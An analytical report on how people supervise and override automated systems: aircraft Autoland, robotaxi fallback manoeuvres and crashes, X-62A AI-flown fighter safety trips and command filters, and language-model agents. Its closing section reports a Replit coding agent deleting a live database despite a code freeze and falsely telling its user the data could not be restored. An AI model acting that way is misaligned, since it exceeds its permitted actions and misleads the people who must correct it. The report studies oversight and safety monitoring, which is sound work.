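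| Operator's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The cabin lost pressure rapidly as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet | Barstad heard a pilot report lost pressurisation, but the altitude and speed of the loss come only from the operator |
| Both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks | Barstad thought the voice he heard came through a mask |
| Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically | Garmin confirmed that Autoland activated, but its statement did not give the trigger |
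| Neither pilot was incapacitated | Barstad heard one pilot speaking |
| They left Autoland on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained pressure loss | None |
| They monitored it and were ready to take over | None |

According to the operator, the systems engaged when the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. By the FAA's description, however, that should have started only the emergency descent, and Autoland would have followed if the pilots then gave no input. If the King Air's system worked this way, the crew let Autoland take control as well as keep it. The system cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who is unconscious.

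On the tower recording, the automated voice reported the aircraft two miles south of Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and 19 minutes from landing. It was presumably still far too high to land, and its track shows a wide circle southeast of the airport. Controllers closed the airport to other traffic. One said "if you can hear me" to the King Air and cleared it to land on any runway. The aircraft landed safely on the runway Autoland had chosen.

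Some pilots commenting online doubted that the cabin had lost pressure, partly because the aircraft flew again the next day. It flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough that the pilots needed neither cabin pressure nor oxygen masks. One would expect an aircraft with an unrepaired pressurization fault to fly that low, but the altitude does not prove there was a fault.

### Why Autoland could be less reliable than an airliner's system

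Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades. Their systems need two or three of each critical component and suitable equipment at the airport. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting all these requirements and the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would have made Autoland too expensive for most small aircraft.

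Garmin argued that Autoland should instead be compared with what would happen without it. Bailey Scheel, the project manager, said in 2019 that "the catastrophic event's already happened" by the time Autoland takes over. If the only pilot has died, the passengers will probably die too, so a system that usually lands safely is much better than nothing. American and European regulators generally agreed, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

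Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of flights without an able pilot would crash if nothing intervened, and that 1% would crash if Autoland took over. Even this 1% failure rate would cause few accidents, because pilots rarely become incapacitated. If Autoland had to take over once per million flight hours, its failures would cause one crash per 100 million hours.

Now suppose that two healthy pilots would crash once in 1,000 emergencies like the one over Colorado. Handing the aircraft to an unsupervised Autoland would then make a crash ten times as likely. If the pilots supervise Autoland, the risk depends on how many of its failures they catch and correct in time.

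| Who flies | Share of Autoland's failures the crew correct | Chance of a crash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | – | 95% |
| Autoland, unsupervised | 0% | 1% |
| Autoland, supervised | 80% | 0.2% |
| The crew | – | 0.1% |
| Autoland, supervised | 95% | 0.05% |

On these numbers, supervised automation is safer than the pilots alone only if the pilots correct more than 90% of its failures. Certification did not require showing that they could, because it was based on the assumption that nobody would be supervising. Straub said that Garmin had designed the system to work if the crew could do nothing, not to exclude a working crew.

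Autoland had activated at least once before while the pilot was still able to fly. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes the case. In September 2024 an unidentified object hit a Cirrus Vision Jet on approach to Austin, Texas, and the pilot reported that this triggered Autoland. Preliminary data showed two activations of 10 seconds each. Garmin probably calls the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish" because the pilot landed the aircraft in Austin.

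### Supervising a system designed for passengers

Garmin expected passengers to activate Autoland and worried that frightened passengers would interfere with it. The company gave them a touchscreen that kept their hands away from the flight controls while they talked to air traffic controllers. It spent less time considering what a conscious pilot might want, according to The Air Current.

Another pilot in the area recorded one of the King Air's crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel Autoland. IFATCA notes that in many places controllers cannot listen to the emergency frequency or are not required to. The tower controller described the King Air as having no radio. Autoland had no message for a conscious pilot, so it kept announcing that the pilot was incapacitated.

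Autoland's most serious limit is that it cannot go around, meaning abandon a landing and climb away. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the pilots would have had to see it, cancel Autoland and climb by hand within seconds. Air France Flight 447 showed how badly a sudden return to manual flying can go even at high altitude. A crew that knows about the limit can prepare for this, but the flight manual supplement did not mention it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had published the limit 14 months earlier, in a notice to controllers and pilots.

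Other limits could also have mattered on this flight:

- Autoland does not detect other aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that it will not follow the instructions of the collision-avoidance system that airliners and many other aircraft carry. IFATCA's paper claims that it can, but the FAA also describes the two systems as unconnected.
- On the King Air that King Air Magazine described in 2023, Autoland did not turn on propeller heating, which stops ice from building up on the blades. The operator reported active icing, so the crew needed to make sure that the heating was on.
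- The flight manual supplement covered only faults before departure or after an unintended activation. It gave the pilots little help in recognising a failure halfway through an automatic landing.

The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could not let Autoland fly while they chose the airport or handled the radio. A mode that allowed this would have suited them much better, but it would also have given a panicking passenger more ways to make a mistake.

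### Were the pilots right to leave it on?

The best argument for the crew's decision to keep the system running is that lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often before a person notices. In 2007 the pilots of another King Air B200 depressurised the cabin at 27,000 feet because the windshield had cracked. According to Twin & Turbine, they had turned off the oxygen supply before the flight and soon passed out. They woke at 7,800 feet and landed, but the aircraft was beyond repair. The Colorado crew did not know why they had lost pressure, so they had good reason to leave on a system that would land the aircraft if their oxygen failed too.

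Leaving Autoland on also reduced their workload in cloud, ice and mountains. The Air Current compares the decision to using the parachute that Cirrus fits to its small aircraft. Other pilots have criticised some who used the parachute when they might have landed without it, but Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives, and its use has become normal.

One argument against the crew is that the flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Franklin (2021) also writes in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, that pilots should not use it when they are fully capable of landing. The operator relied on a different rule, which lets the pilot in command depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The sudden loss of pressure was clearly an emergency, but it is less clear that it required an automatic landing.

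Commenters on Niles's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over* pointed out that the decision also meant controllers had to divert traffic and emergency crews had to prepare for an unconscious pilot. One compared the decision to making a false police report. The comparison seems unfair because the false message was automatic and at least one pilot tried to explain the situation by radio. But cancelling Autoland would have let the crew correct the message on the tower's own frequency.

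Able pilots might also have chosen a better route. A reader commenting below Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* claims that the King Air stayed at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes as it crossed the mountains, and that the crew could have descended much sooner by turning west towards lower ground. Nobody appears to have verified this, but if it is right, Autoland kept a depressurised aircraft at high altitude longer than necessary.

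It was probably reasonable to leave Autoland on at first, but keeping it on through the landing is harder to justify. With 19 minutes left and the airport nearly below them, the pilots seem to have had time to check that they were well, prepare to fly by hand, and then cancel it. They could have pressed the button again if either of them began to feel ill. However, they may have been dealing with problems that the operator did not describe, and the safe landing does not show whether keeping Autoland on was the right decision.

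### Who is accountable?

In The Air Current's view, investigators would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had failed, even if the pilots lacked the information they needed to supervise it. The pilot in command remained responsible and kept final authority under Autoland, since the crew could cancel it at any moment.

That authority was less useful than it appears, because the crew may not have known enough to use it well. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, and the company's Brandon Suarez says it is asking what information and capability a person must have to be held accountable for an aircraft. Its autopilot is for normal use with a pilot supervising, so the company intends to meet the ordinary safety requirements for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing.

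One reasonable approach would hold pilots accountable for deciding to leave Autoland on, and Garmin and the regulators accountable for telling pilots what the system cannot do. Leaving this information out was more defensible when everyone assumed that the pilots would be unconscious, but since December 2025 Garmin has known that conscious crews may leave the system on.

Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, argues that automating every part of a task is generally safer because it removes errors in the interaction between people and machines. Autoland automates the whole landing, but two conscious pilots bring that interaction back. They could cancel a correct landing by mistake or fail to cancel a bad one.

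Air traffic controllers have a similar problem. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) reports that a European research project on automatic landings has not yet settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear while the system chooses the route. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, has no standards for these systems. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be accountable for conflicts caused by unstandardised automation that they have not been trained to handle.

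### Since the flight

The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to open one too, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Neither agency appears to have published findings by mid-October 2026. The FAA told The Air Current that it might update training and procedures. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that Garmin maintained in June that the system had performed as expected and that the company was "learning from this event". Garmin does not seem to have announced any design changes.

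About 1,700 aircraft had Autoland at the time of the flight, and more than 2,500 had it by October 2026. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) lists four models certified that year, including the first twin-engine jets. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one real-world activation so far. Garmin's flight tests are much better evidence of reliability than that single landing, since a system that failed half the time would still have had an even chance of succeeding on its first use.

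## Road vehicles: fallback manoeuvres and disputed control

A fallback manoeuvre is the action by which an automated vehicle tries to reach a safe state. An automated car that cannot continue can usually stop, whereas an aircraft using autoland has to reach a runway before anyone is safe. But a stationary car is safe only in some places, and the vehicle may have to choose one just after a sensor has failed or something has hit it.

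### Asking for help, stopping and pulling over

A vehicle can alert a person in the driver's seat to take over, though some people respond late or not at all. A driverless taxi has to get help from someone outside the car. Robotaxi companies use remote staff to varying degrees, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a team of "fleet response" agents. They mostly answer queries from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, while it continues to drive itself. One agent can therefore serve many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

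If nobody answers or there is no time to ask, the vehicle can stop in its lane or pull over, and neither is always safer. Stopping needs little more than working brakes, but it leaves an obstacle in traffic, like the stationary vehicles in the BlueCruise crashes. Pulling over gets the vehicle out of the way, but requires driving further with the same sensors and maps that may have caused the problem.

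### The United Nations rules

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that have adopted them under a 1958 agreement, including Britain, Japan and the EU members but not the United States. Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers vehicles that drive themselves on motorways while someone sits in the driver's seat. A request for the driver to take over is called a "transition demand". Under the version that applied from 2023, the request must intensify within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Unless there has been a severe failure, the manoeuvre can't start until at least ten seconds after the request.

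At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The software must therefore keep driving safely for roughly half a kilometre after it issues a takeover request. This works for a planned event such as a motorway exit but much less well for a sudden fault, so the regulation allows an immediate manoeuvre when the fault is severe.

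Drivers can override the vehicle by steering firmly enough or by braking harder than it does. They can also use the accelerator, but pressing it beyond a threshold triggers a transition demand. Manufacturers may design the vehicle to weaken or ignore any of these inputs if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, but they do not have to. Outside this exception, the driver has final authority. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those up for amendment in June 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

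On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries outside the 1958 agreement.

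Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative explained this choice to the forum. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their vehicles in service. A safety case can cover situations that no standard test includes, but only if the manufacturer or the reviewing authority thinks of them.

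A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate because a vehicle that stops in a live lane reduces some risks without minimising them.

In an April 2026 comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it by stopping in an unsafe place, nor would they have to report conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. If the final text kept this gap, regulators could miss early signs of a badly chosen fallback.

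### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, made such a choice in a 2023 crash in San Francisco. Most public information about the crash comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studied both, notes that the technical analysis is redacted.

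A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until then the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both her and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

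Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found three errors behind the car's decision to move. The software had lost track of where the woman was, had misidentified the part of the car that hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The monitor did detect a collision, but the switching logic chose the wrong fallback because its description of the collision was wrong.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a real side collision, because both vehicles are blocking traffic and nobody is likely to be underneath. But pulling over by mistake was much worse than staying put by mistake, because it could drag someone and cause injuries that nobody can undo. If the car had stayed where it was after a harmless scrape, it would have held up traffic and run some risk of being hit from behind at city speeds. It could still have pulled over a minute later, once a person had checked the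 camera images.

Suppose that after an unclear impact on a city street there is a 1% chance that a person is trapped, and a 0.1% chance that a car left in its lane will suffer a serious second crash. If moving would almost certainly injure a trapped person badly, pulling over is about ten times as dangerous as staying put, so even a small chance that someone is trapped is reason enough not to move. On a motorway, the chance of a trapped person might be only 0.01% and the chance of a serious second crash 2%, which makes pulling over far safer. These numbers are made up, but they show why one rule for every collision is a poor design.

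Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A remote helper could have done the same only if the car had waited. The car moved at no more than 7 mph, so it took at least two seconds to travel the 20 feet, and probably about four because it started from rest. That is too little time for someone in an office to receive an alert, understand the pictures and intervene.

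In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after collisions like this one. The update corrected the known error, much as Airbus corrected the algorithm behind Flight 72, but it did not show that the software could recognise every situation in which moving would be dangerous.

Cruise's first accounts of the crash made it harder for regulators to see the problem. Fortune (2024) reports that the company at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. This is a reason for caution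 about who knew what, but it matters less for Exponent's account of the car's mistakes, which is unflattering to the company that paid for it.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stayed still when they should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise car's error. A power failure in San Francisco had turned off traffic lights at major junctions and affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

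The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses, which contributed to congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

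A modest number of extra requests can stop a fleet by creating a backlog. Suppose ten agents each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On a normal day the cars send 200 an hour, and no car waits long. If 500 cars each meet ten dark signals an hour and request confirmation at one in five of them, they add 1,000 requests an hour. The total is then 1,200, twice what the agents can handle.

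| Time since the power failed | Requests received | Requests answered | Wait for a new request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 600 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 600 | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2 hours |

The agents are working at their usual speed, but a car that sends a request after an hour has to wait an hour for an answer. If the cars sent requests at one signal in 20 instead, they would send 450 an hour in total, with no lasting backlog. In practice, cars stuck waiting would reach fewer new signals and so send fewer requests.

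A company that plans for the average number of requests implicitly assumes that cars get into difficulty independently of each other. A power cut is a common-cause failure that gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty within minutes, and stalled cars can then block others. Stanford CIS reported that images from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the remote system treats each car as a separate case.

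Lost connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection cannot ask for help. In its account, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention the networks. Extra agents would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car that cannot reach them. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars had already stopped across San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, according to Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022).

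Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in groups. Its main remedy has been to send cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but each request was also a check on the car's judgement. If some of those checks caught mistakes, the cars will now make those mistakes unsupervised. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that this risk is small, though Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to go.

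The remedy is also specific to power cuts. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman arguing that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable traffic lights and phone networks and leave rubble on the road, so driving on decisively might be the wrong response. A more general safeguard would be to give each car a reasonable default action to take if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds. At a dark junction, it could turn into a side street and park, provided it could do so without a remote agent's permission.

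### The Gothenburg bus

Unlike a remote helper, a safety driver is at the controls and should be able to correct a vehicle immediately. On 25 May 2026, a self-driving bus with a safety driver on board stopped abruptly in the centre of Gothenburg, and a tram ran into the back of it. The bus had been carrying passengers for about an hour. The Turkish company Karsan made the bus, and the transport operator Vy was running it for the regional transport company Västtrafik.

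The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated machines, summarises Vy's internal investigation. The bus was driving itself when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. The safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt.

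The driver was braking lightly, but the system braked harder than the driver wanted. Pressing the brake pedal can add to the braking the computer commands but cannot reduce it. To reduce it, the driver would have had to take full control of the bus in less than three seconds. Takeovers in simulator studies take about that long on average, and this driver had received no request to take over. The summary does not establish whether the driver's light braking affected how hard the system braked.

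After the crash, Karsan maintained that the system had followed the rules and that the tram had been too close. Vy agreed that the tram probably had not kept enough distance, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. If the bus slowed at a steady rate, it travelled about 10.7 metres before stopping, which gave the tram 22.7 metres to stop in. A tram driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled nearly 12 metres before braking, and would then have had to brake at about 2.8 m/s², close to what a typical tram can manage in an emergency. The gap was very small, but a gentler stop might well have prevented the collision.

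The operator knew that the bus might brake like this. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reports that a sign on the back told other drivers to keep their distance because the bus could brake suddenly. According to Magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), Vy had also identified this kind of situation in its risk assessments. Its main safeguard was for the safety driver to take control, and Vy found that this had not happened. In effect, the light braking did not count as a takeover. It would be unfair to blame only the driver, who had responded to the approaching vehicle but would also have needed to predict how the system would react to it.

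The Swedish Transport Agency withdrew the bus's permit in early July. It had already found deficiencies in how the bus behaved in some situations and in the safety driver's ability to intervene, and it concluded from the crash that later changes had not removed the risks. An investigator at the agency told Swedish media that the crash was only one of the reasons for the decision (Omni, *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock*). Västtrafik then abandoned this part of its trial. The same type of bus received approval in 2026 to run without a safety driver in Stavanger, Norway, after four years of testing there, so the problem may have had more to do with Gothenburg's traffic than with the bus alone.

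### The Texas crash

Less than four weeks after the machine's command prevailed over a person's in Gothenburg, a driver in Katy, Texas, overrode the automation in a Tesla Model 3. On 19 June the car was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a person inside. The NTSB published these preliminary findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

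The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver fully responsible. Data from the car showed that he "manually overrode" FSD before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* goes further than this, stating in its summary that, according to the NTSB, the driver caused the crash and FSD did not. But the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its findings do not establish when the driver pressed the accelerator, how long he held it down, or whether FSD was still steering. In many driver-assistance systems, pressing the accelerator overrides only the control of speed, so FSD could have remained engaged while the driver overrode its speed control.

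The two crashes are therefore known in different detail:

| | Gothenburg | Katy |
|---|---|---|
| The person's input | Light braking | Accelerator pressed to 100% |
| Whose command prevailed | The system's | The driver's, at least over speed |
| Result | Tram hit the bus; no serious injuries | One death; driver slightly injured |
| Still unclear | Whether the light braking affected the system's response | Why the driver pressed the pedal, and what FSD did afterwards |

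The driver's reason for pressing the pedal matters most for the question of authority. According to The Next Web, he told police that he had passed out, although his phone contained searches about FSD not being aggressive enough. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. If he pressed the pedal deliberately, the car carried out a conscious person's choice to do something extremely dangerous. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake, it did the opposite of what he wanted. If he was unconscious, he made no decision, and the weight of his foot overrode the automation. Autoland has the same weakness when a pilot slumps over the yoke.

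An exception like the one in Regulation 157 would be useful in all three cases. A car that detects a house straight ahead could ignore the accelerator, whatever the driver's reason for pressing it. But it could also detect an obstacle that isn't there and ignore the accelerator when the driver needs it, for instance to get out of the way of a lorry. Full acceleration towards the end of a residential street is almost never right, so the case for limiting it there is strong. A softer version could cut the power for a second or two, sound an alarm, and restore control if the driver released the pedal and pressed it again, which an unconscious driver would not do.

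CTV News reports that the new UN regulation does not cover assisted systems, so it would not settle the matter even in countries that adopt it. In a car with an assisted system, such as FSD (Supervised), the driver is supposed to guard against the system's mistakes, but there may be no equally strong safeguard against mistakes by the driver.

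## AI controllers: the X-62A fighter and software agents told to stop

Investigators could trace the 737 MAX crashes to rules that Boeing's engineers had written for MCAS. A learned controller has no comparable rules to inspect. Its behaviour depends on many numbers that a computer adjusted during training, so it is harder to specify what the controller should do and to notice when it is going wrong. Machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, since 2022. Language-model agents, which operate software, have raised a more basic problem by continuing after their users told them to stop.

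### Why learned controllers are hard to check

Engineers often train flight agents by reinforcement learning, which Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*. Over thousands to millions of simulated interactions, the agent receives rewards or penalties and adjusts its neural network to earn more reward. The engineers choose the reward but do not specify what the aircraft should do in each situation. If they forget to penalise lingering in another aircraft's wake, for example, the training does not discourage it.

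Testing cannot easily fill this gap. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional methods may take hundreds of billions of hours of tests. Zheng and colleagues write that a model's good benchmark scores do not establish that the whole system is safe, because information can get lost or distorted between the sensors, the model and the physical action.

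A learned controller can also fail without giving a monitor any clear signal. A dead computer stops sending commands, but a neural network in an unfamiliar situation still sends them in the usual format. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour. They argue that the model's own confidence cannot replace an outside check, because a model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen.

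Engineers therefore often have the monitor check the aircraft's state, as in a Simplex design, rather than look for the network's mistakes. This works less well for an agent that manages files, because the user may want a file deleted.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft and run experimental control software. In early December 2022, developers working for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) loaded AI agents into it and flew it several times, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents' main task was dogfighting, or air combat within visual range, against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose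 engagements. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the X-62A's automatic limits in an analysis of a hypothetical test. The aircraft confines experiments to a narrower range of conditions than an F-16 can fly in. Its simulation system may monitor quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed, g-load, roll rate and the movement of the control surfaces. If any of these crosses its limit, a "safety trip" turns off the experimental controller, restores normal F-16 handling and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots can also disengage the AI without its involvement.

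This resembles Simplex, except that the backup is a person whose response nobody can verify in advance. The same kind of handoff went wrong on Air France Flight 447, but the conditions here are much better. The safety pilot is already watching for trouble, and the aircraft should still be controllable because the trip occurs inside the F-16's real limits.

The safety trips cover only the aircraft's own condition, so an agent could fly smoothly into another aircraft without setting one off. If the closing speed in the dogfights was 1,200 mph, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have met in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot almost no chance to notice the error, disengage the agent and turn away.

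Hobbs and colleagues describe a hypothetical test in which a neural network joins formation with a piloted aircraft. They added a separate automatic function to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. This function would act before the safety trips or the pilot needed to. In an earlier formation test on the same aircraft, the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. Hobbs and colleagues also note that the AI's behaviour could distract the safety pilot, the last safeguard, when the pilot needed to intervene.

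The trips make it practical to fly agents that nobody has fully verified. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme.

### What the lack of interventions shows

The X-62A made 21 test flights in the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between agents, but never had to take over flying. Kohler reports a slightly narrower claim from the Air Force, that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights". FlightGlobal reports that when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024, neither he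 nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

This is a good record for a first attempt, but 21 flights can't rule out a fairly high rate of interventions. If every flight had the same independent chance of needing one, the upper 95% confidence limit would be

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13,

or about one flight in eight. The flights were not really repetitions of one experiment either, since the team kept changing the software and tried several agents.

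Automatic safety trips could also disengage an agent, as the pilots' switch could. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published how often the trips did so. Ten such disengagements would mean that the agents often reached the limits and that the limits worked, but if there were none, the flights provided little evidence about the handoff.

Officials also declined to tell Defense News how often the AI beat the human pilot. They said the flights were meant to demonstrate safe testing, which is a fair reason not to treat them as a contest. But the win rate would help outsiders interpret the lack of interventions, because an agent that flew cautiously would rarely need one and would probably lose most of its fights.

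DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, told Aerospace America that the agents on these flights had "perfect" information from simulations instead of live sensors. The flights therefore did not test how the agents would handle the kind of false reading that the computers on Qantas Flight 72 and the 737 MAX acted on.

### Limiting a command instead of disengaging the agent

A safety trip ends the experiment each time it acts, while a safety filter only adjusts the agent's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter on a neural-network controller in a simulation of the X-62A.

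In September 2024, the team behind *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* flew a related system on the real aircraft, with a human pilot giving the commands instead of an AI. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

where λ = e^(−βh) as long as h is not negative. Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β determines how sharply the system intervenes. Suppose the margin is in seconds and β is 0.5. The backup then contributes about 2% of the command with 8 seconds of margin, 37% with 2 seconds, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

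Blending can be dangerous, as in the example of a vehicle steering around a tree. This design addresses the problem by giving the backup full control at the edge of the recoverable region. The proof depends on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

The system completed all 14 test points over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. The g-load exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A more aggressive setting would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control.

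A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but a learned agent might issue combinations of commands that no pilot would try. In April 2026 the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler mentions these tests in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but does not give their results.

### Live sensors and standard F-16s

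The April 2026 flights also replaced some of the perfect information with real data. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the readings to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin supplied the sensor and developed the agents, and its announcement does not give the number of interventions or failed attempts.

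In July 2026 an AI agent flew a modified F-16 from the standard fleet for the first time. According to DARPA (2026), the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and engineers did not have to alter the jet's core software. On the first flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and then resumed control to land, according to Aerospace America.

DARPA plans to move from one-on-one dogfights to four-against-four battles, and to add electronic warfare. This should be a much harder test of the handoff. Jamming or deception could mislead the agent, and also an automatic monitor and the pilot if they use the same data. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in such conditions and how far people could trust it.

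### Two agents that ignored instructions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and other software carries them out. The two best-known cases of such agents acting against an instruction come from their users' public accounts, with screenshots, rather than from independent investigations. Neither case involved a vehicle, and nobody was injured.

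In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin was able to restore the data, although the agent had told him he could not.

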